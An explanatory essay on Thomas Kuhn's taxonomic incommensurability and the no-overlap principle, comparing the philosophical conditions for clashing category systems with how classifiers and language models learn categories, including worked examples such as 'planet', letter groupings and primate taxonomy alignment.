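# Kuhn's taxonomic incommensurability and the categories that neural networks learn

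## What Kuhn meant by a taxonomy of kinds

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science, best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued there that science does more than accumulate results. Sometimes a scientific community replaces one framework of research, which Kuhn called a paradigm, with another, and he described the two as "incommensurable". He spent much of the next three decades working out what that word should mean, and eventually tied it to classification. Every community has words that sort things into kinds, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". When two communities sort the same things in ways that cannot be combined into a single scheme, some statements in one community's language cannot be translated into the other's. Philosophers call this taxonomic incommensurability.

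Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also sort things into groups. They learn these groups from examples, and one network's groups may not match those of another network or of the people who use it. Kuhn described fairly exactly one way in which two systems of categories can fail to match. Whether networks' categories ever fail to match in this way depends on both what networks do and what Kuhn's description requires.

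### From paradigms to kind terms

"Incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where it meant "without a common measure". In a right triangle with two equal legs, the longest side is √2 times the length of a leg, and no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The two lengths can still be compared, since one is longer. Kuhn held that theories can also lack a common measure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he repeatedly denied that this makes them impossible to compare.

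The idea came to Kuhn in the late 1940s, when he was a graduate student reading Aristotle's physics. Much of it looked like nonsense until he saw that the word translated as "motion" also covered growth, change of quality, and coming into being. In 1962 he used "incommensurable" for nearly every difference between two paradigms: the problems scientists work on, the standards for a good solution, the concepts, even what a trained observer sees. Newton's early critics complained that he had not explained why bodies attract one another. Once his theory was accepted, physicists stopped treating that as a proper question. *Truth and Historicism in Kuhn's Thesis of Methodological Incommensurability* (2023) quotes the passage in which Kuhn argued that no paradigm solves all the problems it defines, so a dispute between two of them depends on which problems it is more important to have solved. Many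 readers concluded that Kuhn thought scientific change was irrational, and he spent years rejecting that reading.

Kuhn first narrowed incommensurability to a claim about meaning. He and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had introduced the term in print in the same year. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that both had claimed that the meanings of words such as "force", "mass" and "element" often change with the theory, and that when they do, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Kuhn now distinguished interpreting an old theory from translating it. He thought that historians can and must interpret it, but that translating it is neither possible nor necessary.

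The second narrowing traced failures of translation to terms for kinds. Kuhn developed this view in essays that followed a series of breakthroughs, which he dated from 1987 on. Commentators disagree about how much of the original idea survived. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, distinguished three stages and judged that the last has little in common with the first. Kuhn saw the last version as a sharper statement of the same insight. Only that version is definite enough to compare with a system of categories and look for a mismatch.

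Kuhn meant to set out his full account in a book, *The Plurality of Worlds*, but died before finishing it. The University of Chicago Press published the drafts in 2022. In the *Editor's Introduction* to that volume, Mladenovic (2022) describes a plan of nine chapters in three parts. Kuhn completed five chapters and part of a sixth, and left sparse notes for the rest. The second part will surprise readers of his earlier work, because it uses experiments in developmental psychology to find out how infants track objects and begin to sort them. It also draws new distinctions among kind terms, some of which are hard to reconcile with his own rule. He never wrote the third part, which was to build a theory of meaning and knowledge on this basis. Much of what we know about his account therefore still comes from the short essays he published around 1990.

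### The two marks of a kind term

The most compact of these is *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990), a presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association in which Kuhn confined his thesis to what he called kind terms or taxonomic terms. These cover natural kinds, kinds of artefact, social kinds and probably others.

A kind term has two distinguishing features. First, its grammar marks it as a kind term. In English, this roughly means that it can take the indefinite article, either alone ("a dog") or within a phrase ("a gold ring"). Some words have to be identified by other features, such as the suffixes they can take. Kuhn regarded this marking as part of the word's meaning, something a speaker must have in the head to use the word properly.

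The second mark is what Kuhn called the no-overlap principle. Two kind terms may share referents only if they are related as species to genus. Dogs may all be mammals, because "mammal" includes "dog", but no dog may also be a cat, and no gold ring may also be a silver ring. Kuhn thought this exclusion makes dogs, cats, gold and silver each a kind. A community's kind terms, together with the relations of similarity and inclusion among them, form its lexical taxonomy, or lexicon.

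The platypus is an animal that breaks the rule. It is warm-blooded and furry, with webbed feet and a beak like a duck's, and it lays eggs but feeds its young on milk. Mladenovic recounts that European naturalists of the eighteenth century could not tell whether the specimen was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax. Kuhn's point was that a community in this position has to redesign part of its taxonomy rather than just add a word to it. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, another essay of the same period, he took up the similar case of whether an egg-laying creature that suckles its young is a mammal. Speakers of the old lexicon do not know what to say. With a revised lexicon, they can answer "yes", but they are answering a slightly different question, because what it means to be a mammal has changed.

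### When two lexicons do not fit together

The platypus is a difficulty within one lexicon. Incommensurability arises between two lexicons when their kinds cross, meaning that a kind in one shares some members with a kind in the other, but each also has members that the other lacks.

"Planet" is Kuhn's main scientific example. For Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose system put the Earth at the centre, the planets were the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Copernicus, who put the Sun there, they were Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The lists share five bodies, but only the first includes the Sun and the Moon and only the second includes the Earth, so neither list contains the other. The sentences "planets travel around the Sun" and "planets travel around the Earth" therefore use one word for two kinds, rather than merely contradicting each other.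 A Ptolemaic astronomer cannot add a term for the Copernican kind to his lexicon without breaking the no-overlap principle.

Kuhn borrowed an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. The English sentence "the cat sat on the mat" has no exact French equivalent. A French speaker can describe any particular case, using *tapis* for one floor covering, *paillasson* for another and *carpette* for a third, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where the English one is. The example works because *tapis* also covers carpets, which English speakers do not call mats, so the two words overlap without either containing the other. Kuhn passed over this detail, but it matters here. If French merely divided mats more finely, its speakers could add a general word for "mat" above the three without conflict, since a genus may contain its species.

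Kuhn listed three mismatches between taxonomies: violations of the no-overlap condition, of the kind-label condition, and of "a restriction on hierarchical relations that I cannot spell out here". He did not explain the third restriction in the address, so anyone testing two taxonomies for incommensurability in his sense is working from an incomplete definition.

People with different lexicons can still understand one another. A historian can learn the Ptolemaic lexicon much as a traveller learns a language, and Kuhn called such a person a bilingual, someone who commands both lexicons and uses each separately. A translator would have to match every statement in one lexicon with a statement in the other that has the same meaning, which is impossible where kinds cross. Bilinguals must always remember which community they are talking to, because the same words can make different statements in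 the two lexicons, and strong evidence for one statement need not be evidence for the other.

Kuhn agreed that bilinguals pool their two vocabularies, but he thought the result peculiar and compared it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". "Grue" applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the next emerald to be green, and nobody expects it to be grue. Philosophers call "green" projectible because it supports expectations about members of the class that nobody has yet examined. Kuhn claimed that terms added from a foreign lexicon are like "grue" in English. Speakers understand them and can discuss them, but must keep them apart from the terms they use to describe the world and make predictions.

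On the rival causal theory of reference, a word such as "water" gets its reference from an original sample and then applies to whatever is the same kind of stuff, no matter what speakers believe about it. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes the common opinion that this theory rules out incommensurability, since part of a term's meaning stays constant while theories change. Hilary Putnam, who applied the theory most directly to the history of science, held that "water" already referred to H2O in 1750. Kuhn replied that H2O includes ice and steam, whereas chemists of 1750 classified substances largely as solids, liquids and gases, and considered water essentially liquid. This reply is not enough, because liquid H2O is simply a part of H2O, and Kuhn needed two kinds that overlap without either containing the other. An older usage that he mentioned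 in passing, in which "water" meant liquid in general, supports him better. That kind overlaps the modern one in this way, because it includes liquids that are not H2O and excludes ice.

### Learning kinds from examples

Kuhn asked how people learn kind terms because he thought the process reveals what they know once they have learned the terms. His favourite example is a child on a walk with a parent who points out geese, swans and ducks. The parent gives no definitions, but after enough examples and corrections the child can name birds it has never seen before.

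The child learns a contrast set, a group of mutually exclusive kinds that fall under a common heading. To learn "swan" it must learn that swans are not ducks and, as Mladenovic puts it, that both are fowl. Any two things resemble each other in some respect, so resemblance to known swans is not enough to determine which birds are swans. The child also has to compare a bird with neighbouring kinds. Suppose a new bird has a long neck and white feathers, like the swans the child has met, and a flat bill, like the ducks. The child calls it a swan because it is more like the swans than like any other kind the child knows. Similarly, a student who learns "liquid" has to learn "solid" and "gas" along with it.

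Two consequences matter for any comparison of classifying systems. First, the method works only if the learner perceives gaps between the kinds. If birds shaded evenly from duck into goose, similarity to examples would not settle the cases in between, and speakers would need an explicit rule. Second, members of a community need not use the same clues. One ornithologist may recognize ducks by their beaks and another by their tails. Kuhn compared them to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinates. They give different numbers for Chicago but still locate the same city, provided that the maps preserve the distances between places. On his view, speakers must share the structure of the lexicon, and two speakers may share it completely even if their criteria have nothing in common.

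Words like "force" do not fit this pattern, because students do not learn them by telling forces apart from neighbouring kinds. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn described how students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newtonian physics, and he found laws of nature built into the lessons. Students learn to measure force with a spring balance, which already commits them to two laws: that the weight and the spring pull on each other equally, and that the spring stretches in proportion to the force. Kuhn then distinguished two routes from "force" to "mass" and "weight".

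- On the first, the teacher lays down Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, and students measure a body's mass by how much it accelerates under a known force. They can then discover by observation that bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses.
- On the second, the teacher lays down the law of gravity and students get mass from gravitational attraction. Now *F* = *ma* is the discovery.

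Students from the two routes talk to each other without difficulty, apply the words to the same things and accept the same laws. They differ only when a prediction fails, for example when there is a stubborn discrepancy in the motion of the Moon. Those who came by the first route are free to alter the law of gravity but are bound by their language to keep the second law, and for the others it is the reverse. If neither repair works and physicists have to change both laws at once, the meanings of the terms change too. Kuhn thought this happened in the passage from Newton to Einstein.

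In his last years Kuhn treated the two sorts of term separately. Ordinary kind terms come with generalisations that, in Mayoral (2024)'s review, *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn*, "admit exceptions", while terms learned with laws come with exceptionless ones. In the drafts of his unfinished book he called terms such as "force" and "mass" singletons, because they belong to no tree of genus and species and have no contrast set. Mladenovic reports that he sometimes applied the no-overlap principle to singletons as well, but that in some of his notes he seems to doubt whether it covers all of them. The doubt is reasonable, because a rule about which kinds may share members is easy to apply to ducks and planets but much harder to apply to mass, which every ordinary body has. Yet Kuhn also thought that incommensurability between distant periods of science arises mainly in singletons.

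### Why kinds may not cross

In 1990 Kuhn stated the no-overlap principle without much argument. In a 1993 reply to critics, he based it on projectibility. Someone who knows a kind term knows some generalisations about its members and expects others to hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument, a thing that belonged to two crossing kinds would fall under two different sets of laws. Speakers would have conflicting expectations about it, their statements would lose their logical connections, and they would eventually fail to communicate.

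Suppose a community expects things of kind *K* to do something and things of kind *L* not to do it. These expectations don't conflict as long as nothing belongs to both kinds. But if an object does belong to both, people who call it a *K* will predict the opposite of what people who call it an *L* predict, even though both are using the language correctly. This is less of a problem when *L* includes all of *K*, because speakers learn *K* as a special case of *L* and know which expectation to drop.

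This reason supports the principle only where the two kinds raise conflicting expectations. If *K* supports predictions about one matter and *L* about another, an object can be both without anyone contradicting themselves. To avoid this problem, the principle could be limited to contrast sets, in which kinds are alternative answers to the same question about an object, but Kuhn's 1990 wording has no such limit. Exceptions weaken the argument further for ordinary kinds. Someone who expects birds to fly, and knows that some do not, is surprised when one stays on the ground but faces no contradiction. The argument is strongest for terms that come with strict laws, but Kuhn was least sure that the principle holds for those terms.

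### Classifiers, language models and probes

Kuhn described his taxonomies as belonging to communities of speakers, though he suspected that animals without language have something like them. Neural networks acquire their categories in a different way, which a few terms are enough to describe.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Its designers choose the list, which is its label set. An image classifier takes a photograph as a long row of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. In the usual design the last layer gives every label *k* a score *s*ₖ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

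*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The probabilities add up to one, so a label can gain only at the expense of the others.

Training sets the weights, which start at random. The training program shows the network labeled examples and computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls (commonly −log *p* for that label). It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats these steps a very large number of times, without anyone specifying what defines a duck.

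A language model is a similar network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its possible outputs are pieces of text rather than kinds of thing. If it groups animals or metals together, the grouping formed because it helped predict text. A learned category is any grouping that researchers find in a trained network's outputs or internal activity, whether or not its designers named it. An image classifier can therefore have learned categories that are absent from its label set.

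Researchers look for such groupings in a network's representations. A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that encodes an input at some internal stage of the network. Each vector can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where inputs that the network handles alike often lie close together. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors without changing the network. For example, they might collect a language model's representations of many animal names, train a probe on half of them to separate mammals from birds, and test it on the other half. If the probe does well on the names it has not seen, a simple rule can recover the distinction from the representations, though the network itself may not use it.

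## When two sets of categories clash

Kuhn's examples show how kinds can cross, but two sets of categories can also differ without clashing in his sense. One may be finer than the other, or one may contain mistakes. To decide whether a given pair clashes, we need conditions that can be checked item by item.

### Trees of kinds

The philosopher Ian Hacking attempted a formal definition in a 1993 essay on Kuhn, *Working in a New World*. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, quotes it. Hacking starts with a class of kinds, *C*, and a relation, *K*, which we can read as "is a kind of". The relation has to be transitive: if poodles are a kind of dog and dogs are a kind of mammal, then poodles are a kind of mammal. It also has to be asymmetric, so that mammals are not in turn a kind of dog. *C* and *K* form a taxonomy if they meet two requirements:

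- One member of *C*, the head, is not a kind of anything else in *C*, and every other member is a kind of it.
- Every member except the head is a kind of some member.

The second requirement is redundant, because the first already makes every other member a kind of the head. Hacking calls a larger collection "taxonomic" if it divides into a finite number of separate taxonomies and no kind falls under two heads.

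Hacking's test case was the collection poison, arsenic, hemlock, vegetable and mineral. Arsenic is both a poison and a mineral, so it falls under two heads and the collection is not taxonomic. But if we add "substance" above the other five, the collection has a single head and meets both requirements, even though "poison" and "mineral" still partly overlap. The definition therefore allows the kind of overlap Kuhn wanted to rule out. McDonough's paraphrase is too strict. It requires that, of any two kinds under the same head, one must entirely include the other. Taken literally, this would mean that dogs and cats could not both be mammals.

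The no-overlap principle needs something in between, which mathematicians call a laminar family. This is a collection of sets in which, for any two sets *A* and *B*,

*A* ⊆ *B*, or *B* ⊆ *A*, or *A* ∩ *B* = ∅.

Kuhn's principle, restated for sets, is that for any two kinds, either one contains the other or they have no members in common. This is enough to produce a tree. Suppose a kind lies inside two larger kinds, *P* and *Q*. Then *P* and *Q* share all the members of the smaller kind, so one of them must contain the other. The kinds above any given kind therefore form a single line from smallest to largest, and each kind has only one immediate parent.

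The argument compares kinds by their members, so it works only for kinds that have members. McDonough points out that "phlogiston" and "aether" may both refer to nothing and yet be different scientific kinds. As sets, they would both be the empty set, which is a subset of every other set and so can't partially overlap any of them.

### Overlap inside one system and between two

McDonough noticed that Kuhn used the no-overlap principle for two purposes. Sometimes Kuhn applied it to the kinds within a single taxonomy, for example to rule out a dog that is also a cat. McDonough calls this the no-internal-overlap principle. At other times Kuhn used it to compare kinds from two taxonomies, which McDonough calls the no-external-overlap principle. The example of "planet" depends only on the second principle, because we can see that Ptolemy's planets partly overlap with those of Copernicus without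 knowing how Ptolemy arranged the rest of his kinds.

If every taxonomy has to be a tree, the external principle follows from the internal one, because adding a kind that crosses an existing kind would break the tree. McDonough illustrates this with two ways of grouping the letters A to E. In the digitised text of his article, the first system has the groups {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and the second has {A, B}, {C} and {D}. These groups do not cut across each other, although he says they do. {A} and {B} lie inside {A, B}, and {C} and {D} lie inside {C, D}, so all six groups fit into one tree, with E on its own under the head. The text may contain a misprint or a scanning error. The example works if the first system has {A, B} and {C, D} and the second has {A}, {B, C} and {D}. {A, B} and {B, C} then share B, but only the first contains A and only the second contains C. {B, C} crosses {C, D} in the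 same way, so no tree can hold all five groups.

McDonough keeps the external principle and drops the internal one, because he finds that working scientists use crossing kinds all the time. But if a chemist can use two crossing kinds side by side, she can also add a kind from another system that crosses one of hers. His account still needs a reason why crossing between two systems should be worse than crossing within one. Kuhn's reason was that crossing kinds raise conflicting expectations.

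Crossing is a better test of incommensurability than the one Hacking used. *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (Khalidi, 1998) reports that Hacking distinguished three ways in which the categories of two taxonomies can be related. They may coincide, they may overlap, or those of one taxonomy may subdivide the lowest categories of the other. He allowed translation only where they coincide. He ruled it out for subdivision because the old kind had no scientific subkinds, so no expression in the new science can both stand for a scientific kind and translate the old name. This assumes that a science has lowest kinds which it cannot divide further, and McDonough notes that Hacking admitted he could make no clear sense of that idea beyond the trivial. Hacking's test would also make incommensurability very common. A classifier with labels for a hundred breeds would clash with any classifier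 that has only the label "dog", although the second could add all the breeds without changing anything it already has.

### Four conditions

Kuhn never listed in one place the conditions under which two systems of categories clash in his sense. The third restriction, which he left unexplained in 1990, might have added another condition.

1. Each system treats its categories as exclusive unless one includes the other.
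2. A kind in one system crosses a kind in the other.
3. The crossing kinds carry conflicting expectations about the things they share.
4. Neither system can add the other's kind without rearranging its own.

The first condition excludes systems whose categories are allowed to overlap. Someone who tags photographs "beach" and "sunset" expects some pictures to have both tags, so another person's tag that crosses "beach" causes no problem. But applying the condition requires deciding what counts as one system. Khalidi considers a weaker rule against crossing that applies only within a single theory. He warns that its defenders could dismiss any counterexample by assigning the two kinds to different theories, unless they have an independent way to tell theories apart. Researchers could dismiss crossings in classifiers' categories the same way, so they should decide which categories are alternatives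 to one another before they look for crossings.

Three items are enough to show that two kinds cross, which is the second condition: one in both kinds, one only in the first, and one only in the second. Showing that two kinds do *not* cross is much harder, because an item not yet examined might supply the missing case. Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, uses a standard example of partial overlap, Aristotle's "motion" and Newton's. Both cover the movement of a physical object, and only Aristotle's covers the growth of an oak. But Wang mentions nothing that is motion only for Newton, so his example shows one kind inside another.

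Wang is more helpful on the third condition, where he draws on Kuhn's 1993 argument about conflicting expectations. Speakers can't isolate the conflict by treating the shared objects as special, because expectations about a kind apply to all its members. Wang's example is the Earth, which he mistakenly treats as a planet for both Ptolemy and Copernicus, though only Copernicus counted it as one. Mars is a better example, because Ptolemaic astronomers expected it to circle the Earth and Copernicans expected it to circle the Sun. Kuhn thought no community could sustain such a conflict for long. Either one term replaces the other or the community divides, and he believed such divisions explain why the sciences keep splitting into specialties.

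Wang applies the no-overlap principle in full only to theoretical terms that come with exceptionless laws. For ordinary kind terms, he limits it to contrast sets. This is sensible, since we accept that an animal can be both a dog and a pet.

The fourth condition seems to follow from the first two, because a new kind that crosses a kind already in a tree cannot join that tree. But there are two ways around this. One is to start a second tree, as people do when they sort the same objects by colour and by shape. This works as long as the two trees don't give us conflicting expectations, which is why the third condition matters. The other is to break the kinds into pieces. We can describe both groupings of the letters in the corrected example by using {A}, {B}, {C} and {D} separately. A Copernican can likewise define Ptolemy's planets as "the Sun, the Moon, and all the planets known to Copernicus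 except the Earth", which lists them exactly. Kuhn could reply that this phrase doesn't name a kind, because it gives us no reason to expect anything of a newly discovered body. "Adding" a kind must therefore mean using it to form expectations as well as being able to list its members.

### How much crossing is enough?

With large samples, a yes-or-no test for crossing is too strict. Suppose one classifier labels 100 pictures "poodle", and another labels 99 of these "dog" along with 901 other pictures. The two categories cross because of a single picture, which is probably a mistake. It is more useful to know how far they cross. The following count is only an illustration and does not come from Kuhn or his commentators. Take the number of items that both categories contain, the number that only the first contains and the number that only the second contains. Divide the smallest of the three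 by the total:

crossing(*A*, *B*) = min(|*A* ∩ *B*|, |*A* \ *B*|, |*B* \ *A*|) / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The result is zero when one category contains the other or when they share nothing. Its maximum is one third, when the three parts are equal. For the poodles it is 1/1001, or about 0.001. For "planet" it is 1/8, because Ptolemy and Copernicus both counted five of the bodies, only Ptolemy counted another two, and only Copernicus counted the remaining one. If two classifiers agree on 40 pictures of ducks, and the first also labels 10 others as ducks while the second labels a different 15, the result is 10/65, or about 0.15.

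More familiar measures of agreement can't distinguish categories that partly overlap from categories that nest. A common one, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two categories combined, which for the two duck categories gives 40/65. It would give the same figure for a category of 40 items inside another of 65. Low agreement between two systems may therefore mean only that one of them draws finer distinctions.

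A score of 0.15 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much crossing arises by chance. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so two copies of one network trained on the same pictures will disagree about some of them. Suppose two copies of the first classifier share 44 ducks and have 8 and 9 unshared ones. Their score is 8/61, or about 0.13, yet we wouldn't say they have different kinds. A score of 0.15 between two different classifiers is hardly above this chance level.

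A fair comparison needs several retrained copies of each model. Five copies of each give 10 pairs within each model and 25 pairs between the two, and there is evidence of a difference only if the scores are clearly higher between models than within them. It also helps to check which pictures are disputed. If the disagreement is noise, these will change from one copy to the next, but a real difference in categories should affect much the same pictures each time. For human categories, researchers can get a similar baseline by having different people sort the same pictures or one person sort them twice.

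A network's disagreement with our categories may be a mistake even when it is consistent. If every copy of a network calls white ducks geese, the network may have drawn the boundary of "duck" differently, or it may have the ordinary category and be bad at recognising white ducks. To tell which, we have to look at the expectations attached to the category, because counting its members can't settle the question.

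The count also requires each item to be either in a category or not, whereas a classifier gives each label a probability. The simplest remedy is to assign each item to its most probable label. This produces ordinary sets, but the labels of one classifier can then never overlap, whatever the network has learned. The alternative is to count in fractions. If one network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 of being a duck and another gives it 0.6, the shared part increases by 0.6 and the part belonging only to the first network's category increases by 0.3.

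Fractions can make categories seem to cross when the networks differ only in confidence. Suppose the second network gives another picture 0.9 and the first gives it 0.6. Both networks classify both pictures as ducks. The shared part is 1.2 and each unshared part is 0.3, so the score is 0.3/1.8, or 1/6, which is higher than the score for "planet". A probability of 0.6 may also mean either that the picture is blurred or that the bird is between a duck and a goose. Only the second concerns the boundary of the kind. Kuhn's principle does not cover such cases, because he assumed that learners perceive gaps between kinds. If many items fall in between, it is doubtful that the system meets the first condition.

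### How biologists compare classifications

When biologists combine data sorted under rival classifications, they have to compare the classifications and not just match the names, because the same name can refer to different groups. In *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned*, Franz, Pier and colleagues (2016) compared the primate classifications in the second and third editions (1993 and 2005) of a standard reference work, *Mammal Species of the World*. They found that nearly one name in three did not refer to the same group in both editions.

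Their method uses five relations between groups:

- **Congruence:** the groups have the same members.
- **Inclusion:** the first lies entirely inside the second.
- **Subsumption:** the first entirely contains the second.
- **Disjointness:** they have no members in common.
- **Overlap:** the groups cross.

Exactly one of these five relations holds between any two non-empty groups. A laminar family allows the first four, and Kuhn's principle forbids the fifth.

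Franz and colleagues entered both classifications into a program together with 402 relations chosen by experts, mostly between species. The program then deduced other relations from these. For example, the species *Microcebus griseorufus* of 2005 lies inside *Microcebus murinus* of 1993. The 1993 classification separates *murinus* from *Microcebus coquereli*, so the 2005 *griseorufus* must also be separate from the 1993 *coquereli*. Pairing each of the 317 groups in the earlier edition with each of the 483 in the later one gives 153,111 pairs, and the program found a relation for every pair.

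*Euler/X* (2014) describes the toolkit that the program belongs to. The program can also detect when the experts' judgments contradict one another and trace the contradiction to its source. Experts who are unsure can enter several relations joined by "or". According to *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change*, there are 32 possible entries, since each of the five relations can be included or left out.

The 1993 and 2005 versions of the genus *Microcebus*, a group of small lemurs, cross: they share some species, but each also includes species that the other lacks. The 1993 version includes *coquereli*, which the 2005 edition puts in a separate genus, *Mirza*. The 2005 version includes four species that had no equivalent in the 1993 edition. But the same zoologist wrote both classifications, changing his mind in between, and could presumably explain exactly what had moved and why. Such cases are routine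 in biology, which suggests that crossing alone is too common to be what Kuhn meant by incommensurability.

The overlap also depends on how the four new species are treated. Franz and colleagues placed them outside the 1993 genus because the earlier edition did not contain them. But if that edition's author had known of them, he might well have put them in *Microcebus*, and then the 2005 genus would lie inside the older one. *Descriptions of four new species of Minyomerus*, a paper about a genus of weevils, makes the opposite choice in a similar case. It judges that the new species fit the older description of the genus, so it treats the old and new versions as congruent.

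The outcome thus depends on whether a kind is a list of known members or a category that extends to new ones. For Kuhn it has to extend, because kind terms carry expectations about things nobody has examined. Franz and colleagues acknowledge that their relations are not objective and that other experts might align the same classifications differently. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage because they can give a trained network the new items and see where it puts them.

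Rees, Franz and Sterner (2026) propose a procedure close to this in *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies*. It compares groups through exemplars, which are sample members with a known place in both classifications. By default these are type specimens, the individual specimens that determine what a species name applies to, but photographs or genetic sequences would also work. The program lists the exemplars in each group and uses the relation between the two lists as its estimate of the relation between the groups. It assumes that different accepted groups under the same parent never overlap, which is the first of the four conditions.

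The same procedure can compare two classifiers if a shared set of pictures replaces the specimens, but it has the same weakness. Rees and colleagues count the lack of a shared exemplar as evidence that two groups are disjoint, so a small sample can hide a real overlap. The method also leaves out expectations, so at best it can establish the second condition, and the third needs a different kind of evidence.

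### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Eighteenth-century chemists gave the name "phlogiston" to a substance they thought burning bodies released. No such substance exists, so the category has no members to compare, but Kuhn certainly meant to include cases like this. Wang's alternative account deals with them better.

Wang thinks it was a mistake to explain incommensurability as a failure of translation. He argues that nobody has a clear enough notion of translatability, and that translation is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. He relies instead on Kuhn's 1990 distinction between two steps in judging a scientific statement. We first ask whether the statement is a candidate for being true or false at all, and the answer depends on the lexicon. If it is, we then ask whether the evidence supports it.

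According to Wang, a chemist who rejects phlogiston can't call the sentence "element *a* contains more phlogiston than element *b*" false, because it presupposes that phlogiston exists. The sentence has no truth value in the chemist's language, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. Wang finds another in physics. For Newton, it was always either true or false that two events happened at the same time. In relativity, if the events are far enough apart compared with the time between them, their order depends on the coordinate system, so the question of which came first has no answer unless a coordinate system is specified.

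These gaps obstruct communication because discussion depends on a rule against accepting both a statement and its denial. If *P* is either true or false, "not both *P* and not-*P*" is true. If *P* is neither, then in Wang's logic "not both *P* and not-*P*" is also neither, so the rule no longer applies and the two sides can't even disagree. Wang therefore calls two scientific languages incommensurable when the core sentences of one lack truth values in the other because their taxonomies do not match. He recognises two forms of mismatch. Either the kinds overlap in the way Kuhn's principle forbids, or the two taxonomies have hardly anything in common, which he thinks is true of traditional Chinese and Western medicine. The four conditions do not cover the second form, since kinds with no shared members cannot cross.

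The word "planet" seems to pose a problem for this account. Wang lists "planets revolve about the earth" among the core sentences of Ptolemaic astronomy, but a Copernican who has learned the Ptolemaic list of planets can check the sentence one body at a time. The Moon revolves around the Earth and Mars does not, so the sentence comes out false, and there seems to be no truth-value gap. Wang could reply that the two taxonomies give access to entirely separate sets of possible facts, as he says at one point, but he also quotes Kuhn's view that the possible worlds of different lexicons largely overlap. He also admits that philosophers have long disputed whether truth-value gaps can be allowed at all.

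Crossing kinds and truth-value gaps are better treated as separate problems. "Planet" is a good example of the first and "phlogiston" of the second. The problems also require different tests. An image classifier sorts pictures but makes no statements, so researchers can look for crossing kinds in its output but not for truth-value gaps. Language models produce sentences, so they could in principle have either problem.

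One can use either test without accepting Kuhn's more radical claim that scientists with different taxonomies live in different worlds. In *Taxonomic incommensurability*, Sankey agrees that translation fails between the two sets of kinds, but argues that this is compatible with realism. Comparing members even seems to support his view, because it assumes that both systems sort the same things.

### Measuring what gets lost

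In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) suggests describing incommensurability as a quantity, the difficulty of constructing an "alignment map". Such a map converts one person's or system's internal representation of a situation into a form that another can process. The receiver does not have to agree with the sender or end up with the same representation. Takahashi cites Kuhn's 1962 book but does not discuss the no-overlap principle.

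The conversion usually loses something, and Takahashi offers a formula for the loss:

Δ*I* = *I*(*T*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*′; *Y*)

*Y* is what the sender is trying to determine, *T* is the sender's representation and *T*′ is the converted version. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

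The letter groups show how this quantity relates to crossing. Suppose A, B, C and D are equally likely, the sender's message is which of its groups a letter belongs to, and the receiver records only its own group for that letter. If the sender's groups are {A, B} and {C, D} and the receiver's are {A}, {B, C} and {D}, the receiver can recover the sender's group when the letter is A or D. When it is B or C, both of the sender's groups are equally likely, so the receiver loses one bit. This happens half the time, so the average loss is half a bit. The table gives the losses in both directions for this pair of groupings and two others.

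| First system | Second system | Do any groups cross? | Loss from first to second | Loss from second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C, D} | {A}, {B, C}, {D} | Yes | 0.5 bit | 1 bit |
| {A, B}, {C, D} | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | No | 0 | 1 bit |
| {A}, {B}, {C, D} | {A, B}, {C}, {D} | No | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit |

In the second row, one system is finer than the other, so information is lost in only one direction. Information can be lost in both directions without any groups crossing, as in the third row, which uses the groups from the digitised text of McDonough's article. There, each system is finer than the other in a different place, but all the groups fit into one tree. A measure of information loss would therefore indicate a problem in many cases that don't violate Kuhn's principle.

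Nobody can yet apply Takahashi's full proposal to real systems. He says that his equations are not an estimation method that someone could run, and he describes the formula for information loss as only a guide to where the theory should go.

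## Objections from chemistry, biology and ordinary speech

Kuhn offered the no-overlap principle as a description of words that scientists and ordinary speakers already use. If kinds within a single science often cross, finding a crossing between two systems of categories is not enough to show that they are incommensurable. Several philosophers have argued that scientific kinds do cross, and experiments on everyday words suggest that ordinary categories do too.

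### Crossing kinds in science

The periodic table sorts the chemical elements in two ways. Its columns are families of elements that react in similar ways, such as the alkali metals and the halogens, while shading divides the same elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals. McDonough points out that the two divisions do not nest. Column 5A, for example, runs from nitrogen, a nonmetal, through arsenic, a semimetal, to bismuth, a metal. Bismuth belongs to both the family and the metals, nitrogen only to the family, and iron only to the metals. However, the two kinds McDonough names to make his point, "metal" and "halogen", do not overlap, since the textbook he quotes describes all the halogens as typical nonmetals.

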